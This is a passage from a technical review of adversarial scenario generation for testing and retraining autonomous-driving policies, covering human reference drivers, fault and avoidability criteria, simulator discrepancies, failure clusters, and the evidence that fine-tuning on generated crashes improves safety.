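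Selection could have made the human drivers look unusually capable, because nearly all the candidate events were near-crashes and the final set included no crashes. Olleja and colleagues think this had little effect, since only three of the 685 candidates were crashes. They believe the drivers, two thirds of whom were under 35, were average or somewhat less careful than average. A careful driver should respond earlier than they did, which makes the threshold model's late responses harder to defend.

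The two models are still useful together. If the threshold model avoids a generated cut-in and the driving policy does not, the policy has clearly failed. If even the Fuzzy Safety Model crashes, a careful human would probably have crashed too. If the Fuzzy Safety Model avoids the crash but the threshold model does not, the result is inconclusive, and a developer should report it as such. Neither model steers, and the annex covers only cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and a car ahead leaving the lane to reveal a slower vehicle. It therefore offers no reference driver for the junction scenarios that KING and FREA generate.

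### The broader rules of 2026

UN News (2026) reported in June that the UN forum had adopted a regulation requiring automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, identifies the two new texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They cover systems that take over the whole driving task, at least under certain conditions. The manufacturer must support its safety claim with an audited management system, extensive testing and monitoring on the road.

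The new rules extend the careful-human standard well beyond lane keeping, but its meaning is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal from May to ask manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the standard. They could use a reference driver or judge the car's behaviour directly. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance was due for review in September, and a vote was expected the following March. Two manufacturers may therefore both use defensible methods and still disagree about whether the same generated crash counts as a failure.

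The human standard is also a minimum in the older regulation. Under its annex, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that humans could not, and under its general requirements they must avoid any collision they can safely avoid without causing another. A developer therefore should not dismiss a crash just because a human would have crashed too.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with a simulated driver called NIEON, which stands for non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how NIEON times its responses. Its reaction time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that another road user is not behaving as expected, so it reacts sooner to a sharp swerve than to a slow drift. Olleja and colleagues find that the UN models lack this sensitivity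 to urgency.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), also at Waymo, simulated real fatal crashes with either the NIEON model or Waymo's system in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's error. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system prevented 75%.

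The set of crashes was small, and the company under assessment built both the reference driver and the simulation, but the comparison shows why attentiveness matters as a standard. The reference driver, which is never distracted, still failed to prevent over a third of these crashes. A generated crash is therefore not necessarily a policy failure when another road user started it and the ego vehicle was paying attention.

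### Who was at fault

Fault has a practical advantage, since courts and insurers use it, and software can sort thousands of crashes by simple rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the basis of ScenePilot's physical score, is the best-known attempt to define it formally. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the safe distance behind another car as

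$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a$ is how hard the rear car might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$, while the front car may brake as hard as $b_{\max}$.

RSS specifies the formula but not its parameter values. With a response time of one second, $a$ = 2, $b_{\min}$ = 4 and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s², the safe distance in the cut-in example is 72.5 m. The distance is so long because the intruder might brake to a standstill at any moment. Ruan and colleagues call the RSS distances intentionally conservative, because they would exclude many near-crashes that a car could still avoid.

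| Standard | Gap needed in the example | When the gap is measured |
|---|---|---|
| One-second reaction, braking at 6 m/s² | 13.3 m | When the ego vehicle could first react |
| UN cut-in rule | 8.1 m | Intruder's tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking |
| UN threshold model | 15.7 m | Intruder is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| RSS with the values above | 72.5 m | When the intruder cuts in |

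An intruder that cuts in 20 m ahead is reckless by these RSS values. But an ego vehicle that responds within a second can easily avoid the collision, so a developer who discarded every crash caused by the other driver would not notice that a policy never brakes for cut-ins. Such a policy violates RSS, which also requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

Simpler fault rules can instead count unavoidable crashes as the policy's fault. Under the nuPlan benchmark's rules, the ego vehicle is generally at fault if its front hits another road user, and not at fault if another vehicle hits it from behind. If a car cuts in 5 m ahead, the ego vehicle has no time to brake, but the crash still counts as its fault because its front hits the car. Pal and colleagues used these rules to classify crashes after cut-ins with braking, so some of the 23% to 26% at-fault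 collisions they report may have been unavoidable.

Researchers can also design the search to favor crashes that are the car's fault. Koren and colleagues suggested limiting adaptive stress testing to such crashes. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) followed up in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, using RSS to reward crashes in which the ego vehicle behaved improperly. They report that the original search tended to find unavoidable crashes and repeat the same few types, while the new one found a wider range.

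Avoidability, judged with a stated reaction time, is a better first filter than fault for finding weaknesses in a policy. It counts crashes in which the policy ignores a reckless driver it could have avoided, and excludes those caused by an unavoidable 5 m cut-in. Likelihood can then help decide which weaknesses to fix first. Fault is more useful for questions of liability.

### When the simulator causes the crash

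Even an avoidable crash may be due to the simulator. In the cut-in example, an extra 0.2 seconds of brake delay raises the required gap from 13.3 to 14.9 m. If the gap is 14 m, the ego vehicle crashes in a simulator with the extra delay but not in an otherwise identical one without it. Adversarial search makes such cases more common because many methods stop as soon as they find a crash, which is often one that the ego vehicle only just fails to avoid.

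In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2021) used the same search method to test a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. The search found weaknesses in both, but when the same scenarios were run in each simulator, the safety violations were notably different and the cars and pedestrians moved differently. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator.

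A test may give different results even when it is rerun in the same simulator. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2024) reports that this was common in two widely used open-source simulators. A developer should therefore repeat a crash several times before moving to another simulator, since repeating it is the check that takes the least effort.

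A crash that disappears in a second simulator may still reveal a real weakness. The ego vehicle may arrive slightly later, so an adversary on a fixed path misses it even though the policy still ignores cut-ins. Repeating the search in the second simulator and looking for the same type of mistake is a better test than replaying the original scenario. A crash that appears in both simulators might not be real either, because both may use the same simple tyre model or give the policy perfect position data.

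In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) moved from simulation to a test track. Most of the scenarios that had been unsafe in simulation were also unsafe with a real car, but some were not. This suggests that simulation can help select track tests, though the study covered only one car and a few pedestrian scenarios.

### People who interfere on purpose

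All the arguments from likelihood assume that other drivers behave the same way whether or not the ego vehicle is driverless. But a person who wants to stop or provoke a driverless car can choose a manoeuvre because it is rare and the car handles it badly, so its rarity in ordinary traffic doesn't excuse the failure. Safety testers estimate how often a dangerous manoeuvre will occur, while security testers have to assume that somebody may look for it and may repeat it once it works. A trick that works on one car is likely to work on every car that runs the same software.

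People have already interfered with driverless cars in several ways:

- In December 2018, the New York Times reported nearly two dozen attacks on Waymo vehicles over two years in Chandler, Arizona. People slashed a tyre and threw rocks, and some drivers repeatedly tried to run the vehicles off the road.
- In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which made the cars stop and stay where they were.
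- In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car and harassed the woman inside, while the car waited for them to move.

Only the drivers in Chandler attacked the car with their driving, as the adversaries in AdvSim and KING do. In the San Francisco cases, people wanted the car to stop, and it did, as a cautious policy should. Collision rates don't capture this kind of failure. FREA's adversary sometimes blocked a junction or reversed to try again. This behavior seems odd for an ordinary driver but much more plausible for someone who wants to trap the car.

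A driving policy's caution may invite interference. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to argue that pedestrians will step out more freely in front of cars they know will always yield. Pedestrians who do this need not be hostile, but recordings of people around human drivers would still underestimate how often it happens around such cars.

Deliberately causing a crash is riskier for the attacker, who may be injured and will be recorded by the car's cameras. Some people accept the risk of injury to commit insurance fraud. In one well-known scheme, a driver cuts in front of a victim and brakes hard to provoke a rear-end collision. An adversary that cuts in and brakes is therefore a reasonable security test, even if this maneuver is very rare in recorded traffic.

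Avoidability still matters when the threat is deliberate, because no policy can prevent every crash that a determined driver tries to cause. The developer should also measure how hard the impact is, how easily an attacker could repeat the manoeuvre, and whether the car can get its passengers away from someone blocking it. With the 10 m gap and a one-second reaction, braking at 6 m/s² can't prevent the crash, but it lowers the impact speed from 8 to 6.3 m/s.

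## What kinds of mistakes the generated crashes reveal

Once a developer has decided that a crash was avoidable, the next job is to find the mistake behind it. Hanselmann and colleagues sorted the crashes that KING caused with four adversaries, leaving out those that the privileged expert could not avoid. They grouped the rest with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar cases together, and obtained six clusters for AIM-BEV and TransFuser:

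- cut-ins ahead of the ego vehicle, together with rear-end collisions that the ego vehicle causes
- head-on collisions
- collisions while merging
- side collisions with oncoming traffic
- crossing collisions in which the ego vehicle hits the adversary's side
- crossing collisions in which the adversary hits the ego vehicle's side

Cut-ins, rear-end collisions and head-on collisions were the most common crash types for both policies, though Hanselmann and colleagues describe the failures as fairly evenly spread over the six clusters. The numbers are too small to say much more, since AIM-BEV probably had about 44 avoidable crashes, or roughly seven per cluster. All the routes run through junctions, so crossing collisions had more chances to occur than they would in average driving.

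Head-on collisions are surprisingly common among the solvable crashes, given that the expert only brakes and braking does not move an oncoming car out of the lane. The expert probably arrived later than AIM-BEV and found the lane empty.

Two of AIM-BEV's failures occur in situations that a competent driver handles easily. It does not brake when a vehicle stops between two lanes, and it fails to keep a safe distance during a merge. At junctions, it often fails to yield to an adversary crossing its path. TransFuser similarly fails to slow down in time when an adversary stops inside an intersection.

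### Avoiding one vehicle and hitting another

Every other vehicle in a KING scenario is an adversary. AdvSim's scenes also contain cars and pedestrians that stay on their recorded paths, and some of its crashes involve them. Wang and colleagues show several examples:

- The imitation-learned system avoids a fast car that changes lanes behind it, but hits the car in front.
- P3 changes lanes to avoid a reversing bus, and another vehicle hits it from behind.
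- P3 hits a pedestrian who is crossing the road.
- PLT hits a vehicle and two hidden pedestrians at a crossroads.

In the first two cases, the ego vehicle's response to one danger creates another. A test that counts only contact with the adversary would record both as successful escapes.

The imitation-learned system makes the clearer mistake, because it hits a car in front of it. P3's crash is partly due to the test, because the vehicle behind it follows a recording and cannot brake. P3 probably erred by changing lanes without enough of a gap, not by changing lanes at all, since it smoothly passed an obstructing vehicle this way in other scenes.

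PLT's crash may have a different cause. If its lidar could not detect the pedestrians until too late, a planner that weighed dangers better would still have hit them, unless it had slowed down because its view was blocked.

### True positions but no speeds

AIM-BEV crashed on 78.8% of the routes even though it received the true positions of the vehicles around it. The crashes must therefore come from how it plans or from something missing from its input, not from detection errors.

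The main information missing from AIM-BEV's input is speed. According to the supplement by Hanselmann and colleagues, the network receives only a single-moment grid about 38 m across, a point on the route ahead and a red-light signal. It does not receive even the car's own speed, although the controllers that carry out its plan use it.

The expert it copied does know other vehicles' speeds, so two moments can look identical to AIM-BEV even though the expert braked in one and drove on in the other. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the planned position $w$ and the expert's position $W$, and the best single answer by this measure is the median:

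$$\arg\min_w \mathbb{E}\,|w - W| = \text{median}(W).$$

Suppose the same grid occurs ten times in the recordings, with a car at the edge of a junction. Seven times the car is waiting, and the expert drives on at 5 m/s, covering 10 m in two seconds. Three times the car is moving, and the expert brakes, covering only 2 m in the same time. A policy that always plans 10 m has an average error of 2.4 m, while a policy that always plans 2 m has an average error of 5.6 m. Training therefore favours always driving on, even in the three cases where the expert braked.

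In ordinary traffic, a vehicle's position usually indicates its speed. A car between two lanes is nearly always changing lanes, and a car in the middle of a junction is nearly always driving through. An adversary that stops in either place breaks this pattern, which may be why AIM-BEV and TransFuser hit vehicles that stopped there.

Missing speed information is unlikely to fully explain the crashes. The four systems tested in AdvSim received a second of lidar data, long enough to show how vehicles were moving, and their plans still led to collisions in 25% to 42% of the attacked scenes.

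### Traffic missing from the training data

Hanselmann and colleagues favour the explanation that the policies never trained on traffic like this. AIM-BEV learned from 91,000 examples, or 12.6 hours, of the expert's driving. These covered every junction on six CARLA maps, with regular traffic and CARLA's hand-written dangerous situations.

The crashes involved vehicles moving in ways AIM-BEV had not encountered before. Unfamiliar roads cannot explain the crashes, because KING attacked AIM-BEV on four of those six maps. Dense traffic cannot explain them either, because KING succeeded on 86.3% of the routes with only one other vehicle.

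AIM-BEV's results without an attack fit this explanation. The published version by Hanselmann and colleagues gives collision rates for two sets of routes.

| Driver | Longer routes, often with light traffic | Junctions in Town10, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| AIM-BEV | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| TransFuser | 11.9% | 17.5% |
| Privileged expert | 0% | 3.7% |

The figures for the longer routes are consistent with one crash by AIM-BEV and five by TransFuser in 42 drives each, so the gap between the two policies is uncertain. AIM-BEV's much higher rate in Town10 is harder to attribute to chance, but it has several possible causes. Town10 was not among AIM-BEV's training maps, it had 156 background vehicles, and each route included a hand-written situation in which several vehicles entered the junction at once.

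Retraining gives more direct evidence. Further training on regular traffic did not lower AIM-BEV's collision rate at the Town10 junctions, while training that also included the expert's solutions to KING scenarios more than halved it. AIM-BEV evidently needed different examples, not just more. The new examples contain aggressive traffic, put the ego vehicle in positions that are rare in regular driving, and include vehicles whose speed does not match their position. The improvement does not show which of these had been missing.

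### Drift away from the expert's path

Another explanation is covariate shift, the compounding of small departures from the expert's path.

Suppose a policy goes off course with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. If it recovers at once, it spends about $\varepsilon T$ of $T$ steps off course. If it never recovers, the expected number is about

$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the 80 steps of a KING scenario, these figures are 0.08 and 3.2 steps. A per-step error rate that looks negligible can therefore have a large effect over a whole drive.

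AIM-BEV had some protection against drift. Its training procedure rotated half of the examples, along with the path to copy, by up to 20 degrees in either direction so that the policy would learn to return to its lane. This teaches recovery from a wrong heading but not from being too close to the car ahead, because rotation leaves every distance unchanged.

Still, drift is probably not the main cause of the crashes. AIM-BEV rarely crashed on the longer routes, some of which extend to 3 km and gave it far more time to drift than a 20-second KING scenario. This comparison is imperfect because a drifting car has little to hit in light traffic. AdvSim provides stronger evidence because its systems planned only once, from the position the human driver had reached, so their own errors had no time to build up. Their average collision rate still more than doubled under attack.

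An adversary can also put a policy in an unfamiliar situation even when the policy has made no mistake. A car that suddenly cuts in leaves the ego vehicle with a much smaller gap than the expert would have chosen. The mismatch with the training data may resemble the mismatch caused by drift, but more accurate driving beforehand would not have prevented it.

### Cues that accompany the expert's braking

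A policy can also learn to act on the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their example is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the light can predict braking from it and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake. It does well on recordings, where the light and the braking always occur together. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so the cue is missing when it needs to start braking.

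Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) described a related problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In recorded driving, a stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later. A policy that receives its own speed as input may therefore learn to stay stopped whenever its speed is zero, even after the road has cleared.

AIM-BEV cannot use either shortcut, because its network receives neither a dashboard image nor the car's speed. It also has no earlier frames from which to infer what the car was just doing. Leaving out this information prevents some kinds of causal confusion but makes other vehicles' movements harder to judge.

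A policy may also rely on other misleading cues, such as using a vehicle's position to infer its speed, as in the cases where an adversary stopped in an unusual place. The imitation-learned follower that failed behind a lead car relied on headway in a similar way.

KING's experiments do not show whether AIM-BEV relies on position in this way. A developer could test this by moving the stopped vehicle from between the lanes to the centre of AIM-BEV's lane, at the same distance. If AIM-BEV then brakes, the vehicle's sideways position affects AIM-BEV's decision. But the reason could be only that the recordings contained no vehicles stopped between lanes.

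Retraining AIM-BEV on the same recordings, with other vehicles' speeds added to its input, would better distinguish the explanations. If it then braked for the vehicle between the lanes, the missing speed information was an important cause. If it still failed, a lack of suitable examples would be the more likely cause.

### A planner that cannot change lanes

STRIVE's crashes have a different pattern because its rule-based planner has different weaknesses. Rempe and colleagues divided the crashes into ten clusters, and head-on collisions were the most common. They attribute this partly to the planner's inability to change lanes. The planner follows the nuScenes lane map, which has no links between adjacent lanes, so it cannot swerve around an oncoming car.

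They then tried 432 combinations of the planner's settings, including its maximum speed, its maximum acceleration and how much collision risk it accepts. In one version, the planner switched to new settings two seconds before the expected crash. Most of the collisions that were head-on, from behind or with a vehicle coming from the front right still happened with every combination, which suggests that the planner needed a new ability to avoid them.

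This is better evidence about cause than the clusters alone, because it changes the planner and keeps the traffic the same. It is not conclusive, since two seconds may be too late for some settings that would have worked earlier. Adding lane changes and rerunning the same scenarios would test the cause more directly.

STRIVE produced many more cut-in crashes against a car replaying a recorded human path than against the rule-based planner. The replayed car cannot brake when someone cuts in, while the planner reacted and avoided many of these crashes. The search method was the same in both cases, so the difference probably reflects what each driver could not do.

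The search method also affects which crashes appear. STRIVE's rule against attacks from behind should reduce rear impacts, while KING's junction routes make crossing collisions more likely. If two policies were tested with different search methods, a developer therefore cannot compare their weaknesses by comparing crash types.

### What the position at impact leaves out

Rempe and colleagues clustered crashes by the adversary's heading and its direction from the ego vehicle at the moment of contact. Hanselmann and colleagues used a similar method for KING. These clusters are easy to understand, but they omit the vehicles' speeds and everything that happened before the impact.

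One mistake can therefore end up in two clusters. Suppose the ego vehicle and an adversary approach a junction at right angles, both travelling at 5 m/s. Each is 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, so each takes 1.3 seconds to clear the area where their paths cross. If the ego vehicle enters this area half a second before the adversary, the adversary hits its side; if it enters half a second after, the ego vehicle hits the adversary's side. KING's clusters separate these crashes, although the ego vehicle failed to yield in both.

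Crashes in which the vehicles collide in the same position can have different causes that need different repairs. A head-on collision may occur because the planner cannot leave its lane, because it predicted that the oncoming car would turn away, or because it followed a recording and could not react.

Researchers also choose the number of clusters. KING used six and STRIVE used ten, which Rempe and colleagues named by looking at examples. They note that using more clusters, or adding information such as impact speed, would give a finer classification. This would separate hard impacts from light ones, but it still would not show why the ego vehicle failed to brake.

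To identify the mistake behind a crash, a developer has to examine what the system computed beforehand. Most of the systems tested in AdvSim output detections or forecasts along with their plans. In PLT's crash with the hidden pedestrians, these outputs could show whether PLT failed to detect the pedestrians, forecast their movement wrongly, or chose a dangerous path despite a correct forecast. The imitation-learned system in AdvSim outputs only a path, so a developer can't make the same check and would have to change the system's inputs one at a time and rerun the scenario.

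## Fine-tuning on a fixed set of generated scenarios

If AIM-BEV crashed because it had never trained on such traffic, the obvious fix is to train it on that traffic together with the right response. The simplest version uses a fixed set of scenarios, all generated before retraining begins. KING, AdvSim, STRIVE and ScenePilot each report fewer collisions after this kind of retraining. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the generated scenarios, because further training on ordinary data also lowers some of these collision rates.

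### The recipe

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Attack the policy many times and keep the crashes.
2. Drop the crashes for which no escape is known.
3. Obtain correct driving for the remaining scenarios.
4. Mix the result with the regular training data.
5. Continue training the existing policy, then test it on held-out scenarios.

Hanselmann and colleagues followed all five. They attacked AIM-BEV with four adversaries in four CARLA towns and kept about 300 crashes that the privileged expert could avoid. They held out 20% of these for testing and made sure that no starting point of the ego vehicle appeared in both parts. The expert then drove the other scenarios, and its driving became new training data. Fine-tuning minimised

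$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,\,g,\,w)\,\sim\, D_{\text{crit}}\,\cup\, D_{\text{reg}}}\; \lVert w - \pi_\omega(o, g)\rVert_1,$$

where $o$ is the observation, $g$ the next point on the route, $w$ the positions the expert drove to, and $\pi_\omega(o,g)$ the positions the policy plans. $D_{\text{crit}}$ holds the generated scenarios and $D_{\text{reg}}$ the regular data. At 20 seconds each, 240 scenarios contain at most 80 minutes of driving, compared with 12.6 hours of regular data.

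The other three studies changed or skipped some of the steps.

| System | Ego vehicle | Source of correct driving | Data for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| KING | AIM-BEV | Privileged expert | Regular and generated |
| AdvSim | P3 and PLT | Recorded human path | Generated, after standard training |
| STRIVE | Rule-based planner | None (search over settings) | Regular and generated |
| ScenePilot | Driver trained with SAC | None (reward) | Generated |

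### How much of the gain needs generated scenarios

Hanselmann and colleagues also fine-tuned AIM-BEV on regular data alone and on generated data alone. The last three columns of the table refer to the 82 hand-made junction routes in Town10.

| Data for fine-tuning | Collisions, held-out KING scenarios | Collisions, Town10 | Route completion | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% | 86.7 |
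| Regular only | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7% | 86.9 |
| Generated only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9% | 88.4 |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% | 90.2 |

Fine-tuning on both regular and generated data cut the collision rate on the held-out scenarios by 71 percentage points, but fine-tuning on regular data alone cut it by 43. The starting rate was 100% because the set contains only scenarios in which the original AIM-BEV had crashed, so any change to the policy could only improve the score. The adversaries also repeat fixed paths, so a change in the policy's timing may be enough to avoid them. Hanselmann and colleagues included the regular-data control for this reason.

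The Town10 routes are a better test, since nobody chose them because AIM-BEV failed on them, and KING generated no scenarios in that town. Fine-tuning on regular data alone did not help there. AIM-BEV crashed on about seven of the 82 routes after fine-tuning on regular and generated data, compared with 16 after regular data alone. The expert it learned from crashed on three, so fine-tuning on both closed about two thirds of the gap between AIM-BEV and the expert. This is the best evidence in the four studies that training on generated scenarios helps. However, the difference is only about nine routes, and each figure comes from three evaluations of one trained model.

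AdvSim's experiment has a different control, a model fine-tuned on hard recorded scenes. Wang and colleagues trained P3 for 80,000 iterations on recorded driving, then for another 10,000 on either the hard scenes they had selected or scenes generated by AdvSim.

| Training of P3 | Collisions, generated scenes | Collisions, original scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% | 8.5% |
| Then hard recorded scenes | 21.1% | 7.0% |
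| Then generated scenes | 17.7% | 7.3% |

Fine-tuning on hard recorded scenes produced 10.9 of the 14.3 points of improvement, or about three quarters. Generated scenes added the other 3.4 points, about 14 of the 409 validation scenes. On the original scenes, fine-tuning with generated scenes did worse than fine-tuning with recorded ones by about one scene.

The extra gain also takes far more computing. Attacking all 3,953 training scenes would take about ten days on one GPU, while finding the hard recorded scenes only requires checking which possible ego paths would have hit something. A developer with a large archive of recordings should therefore try its hard scenes first, and generate scenarios for dangers the archive does not contain.

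### What counts as correct driving

Wang and colleagues used the recorded human path as the label for retraining, because AdvSim keeps its adversaries off that path. Following it avoids a collision but may still be bad driving, because the human was responding to different traffic.

Suppose the human drove at 15 m/s in a clear lane, and AdvSim puts a car travelling at 10 m/s into that lane, 26 m ahead. After five seconds, the gap is 1 m. The human's path counts as collision-free, so the system is trained to hold 15 m/s, even though holding that speed would cause a collision 0.2 seconds later. The label can also be too cautious. If the human braked for a car that AdvSim has since moved out of the way, the system learns to brake unnecessarily.

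The same problem affects the test. In every generated scene, the human's path is collision-free for the five seconds that count toward the score, so a system that ignored the adversary and planned what the human would have done without it would get a perfect score. Some of P3's improvement may therefore come from learning not to react to the adversary.

The retrained P3 probably learned more than that. In the scene with the reversing bus, where another vehicle had hit the original P3 from behind, the retrained P3 passed the bus smoothly and returned to its lane. The average distance between P3's plans and the human's paths in the generated scenes also fell, from 6.63 to 5.72 m, but this fits either explanation. A closed-loop test that continued for several more seconds would distinguish the two explanations, because a system that holds its speed behind a slower car eventually hits it.

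The privileged expert gives better labels because it responds to the adversary. But AIM-BEV does not receive other vehicles' speeds, so it cannot always predict when the expert would brake. STRIVE's escape paths would have a similar weakness as labels because they rely on knowing what will happen next.

Reinforcement learning needs no labels, so the policy can learn for itself how to escape a dangerous scenario, but it can also learn unwanted behavior that earns reward.

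### The cost to regular driving

Training on KING's scenarios alone gave AIM-BEV its lowest collision rate in Town10, but also its lowest route completion. Adding regular data resulted in fewer than two extra crashes in 82 routes and gave the best driving score.

AIM-BEV's lack of speed information may explain why the mix of regular and generated data matters. In the earlier example, the expert drove on in seven of the ten cases with the same grid, so training favoured driving on. If the generated data add five cases in which the expert brakes at this grid, braking leads by eight to seven, and the policy does best by always braking there. It then avoids the adversary but also stops for the seven cars that were only waiting at the junction. Enough regular data would prevent this switch to braking.

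STRIVE encountered the problem more directly with its rule-based planner. It tested a grid of settings and kept the combination with the fewest collisions, first on regular scenes and then on regular and generated scenes together. The table gives results on held-out scenes.

| Planner | Collisions, regular scenes | Collisions, generated scenes | Impact speed, generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on regular scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.5 m/s |
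| Tuned on both | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.9 m/s |
| Second mode, learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.9 m/s |
| Second mode, ideal switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.4 m/s |

Tuning on both sets raised the collision rate in regular scenes by 1.4 percentage points. The planner would crash in 3.2% of these scenes even with the best settings for each one, so the avoidable part of the collision rate doubled, from 1.4 to 2.8 points.

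The remaining crashes in the generated scenes also became more severe, which the collision rate alone does not show. The retuned planner probably drove faster into some of the crashes it failed to avoid. Preventing only the mildest crashes would also raise the average impact speed, but for that alone to explain the increase, the prevented crashes would have to have averaged only about 0.3 m/s.

The planner had to use the same settings everywhere, so its developers added a second set for dangerous situations. A small learned component chooses between the two sets based on the last two seconds of traffic. This brought the collision rate in regular scenes back to 4.6% and kept most of the improvement in generated scenes. An ideal switch, which always changes settings two seconds before the expected crash, did no better, so recognising danger was probably a smaller obstacle than the planner's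 inability to change lanes.

The percentages for the generated scenes are all consistent with a test set of 35 scenarios. If that was its size, tuning on both sets prevented six crashes. The planner is also not a learned policy, and a neural network can in principle learn both kinds of behaviour without a switch. However, AIM-BEV had lower route completion after training on generated data alone, which suggests a similar conflict.

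Reinforcement learning can make a policy far too cautious. Ruan and colleagues warn that long fine-tuning may teach the car simply to stop. Their training method emphasises crashes heavily, drawing a fifth of every 512-step batch from a store of at most 200 collision steps. Once the store is full, training reuses each of those steps about every second update. The rest of the batch comes from the same fine-tuning runs, with no separate supply of regular traffic.

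To exclude cars that stop, the study reports the saved version with the fewest collisions among those that complete more than 30% of the route. This threshold is low because the dangerous encounter usually comes after the first 30%, so a car that stopped just before it could still qualify. The overall score, which also counts route completion, rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so the drivers probably did more than stop. But the study reports no test in regular traffic, where excessive caution would be easiest to detect.

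### Scenarios from another source

A policy may learn patterns specific to one generator without becoming safer in general. KING's Town10 result is evidence against this, because people wrote the dangerous situations on those routes. The other studies provide weaker tests.

Wang and colleagues tested retrained versions of P3 and PLT on scenes that AdvSim had generated against other driving systems.

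| Scenes generated against | P3, standard | P3, retrained | PLT, standard | PLT, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 6.8% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| NMP | 14.0% | 11.6% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| PLT | 13.1% | 10.8% | 31.6% | 14.3% |
| P3 | 32.0% | 17.7% | 22.2% | 15.1% |

Both systems improved in every row, but they improved most on scenes generated against themselves. P3's collisions fell by 45% on those scenes and by 17% to 22% on scenes generated against other systems. Its collisions on the original scenes also fell, by 14% after training on generated scenes and by 18% after training on hard recorded ones. Most of the improvement on other systems' scenes could therefore come from extra training on difficult traffic in general. Results for the version trained on hard recorded scenes would settle this, but the comparison does not include them.

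All these scenes come from one generator, so they test transfer between target systems, not between kinds of attack. They are also open-loop, and training on generated scenes can improve open-loop results without improving closed-loop ones, as happened with DiffusionDrive in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*.

Ruan and colleagues came closer to testing across generators. They fine-tuned the SAC driver on scenes from either ScenePilot or ChatScene, using eight routes per scenario type, and tested it on the other two routes with pooled scenes from several generators. The average collision rate was 85.4% before fine-tuning, 13.4% after fine-tuning on ChatScene's scenes and 7.2% after fine-tuning on ScenePilot's.

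ScenePilot's lead comes from two of the eight scenario types. After training on its scenes, the driver crashed in 12.5% of lane-changing tests and 7.5% of unprotected left turns, compared with 55.0% and 40.0% after training on ChatScene's. ChatScene's scenes worked better for both obstacle types, with collision rates of 5.0% and 2.5%, compared with 20.0% and 17.5% for ScenePilot's. With about 40 tests per type, neither generator's scenes are clearly better for training overall.

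The study does not break down the results by generator, so it is unclear how well a policy trained on one generator's scenes handles the other's. Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the eight scenario types. A car on the road would need one policy for all eight, and training it on one type could undo what it had learned from another.

The experiment also lacks a control with further training on regular traffic. That matters less than it did for KING, since extra training alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 85% to 7%. But the SAC driver is one of SafeBench's poorly equipped basic drivers, so its improvement is weak evidence of how a capable planner would respond.

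### Fresh attacks and other controls

All four comparisons test the retrained policy on scenarios designed for an earlier version or for another system. The results show that certain known crashes became rarer, but without a new attack on the retrained policy, they do not show that crashes became harder to find.

Retraining a policy against a fixed adversary can make it easier to attack. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden retrained their highway follower against one fixed adversary, then trained new adversaries against it. The retrained follower had roughly three times as many collisions as the original. The task was simple and the adversary was reactive, so the result may not apply to AIM-BEV or P3.

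For KING, it would be straightforward to rerun the original attack against AIM-BEV after each kind of fine-tuning, with four adversaries and the same computing limit, to see whether its success rate falls from 78.8%. The expert should again check whether the crashes were avoidable, because an attack on a stronger policy may succeed mainly by creating unavoidable ones.

A convincing study would also need:

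- a policy that receives the same amount of extra training on regular data, and another trained on hard recorded scenes
- closed-loop tests on scenarios from a generator that played no part in training, with separate results for each generator
- tests in regular traffic that report route completion and impact speed as well as collisions
- several training runs for each kind of data
- one set of scenes for choosing which version of the policy to report, and another for the final test

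The last requirement affects ScenePilot's figures. Ruan and colleagues compared up to nine saved versions of the policy for each scenario type and do not describe using separate scenes to choose among them. If all nine had a true collision rate of 10% and their results on 40 tests were independent, the best would show a rate of about 4% by luck alone. Saved versions of one policy resemble each other, so the actual effect should be smaller, but it still makes the reported collision rates lower than the true ones.

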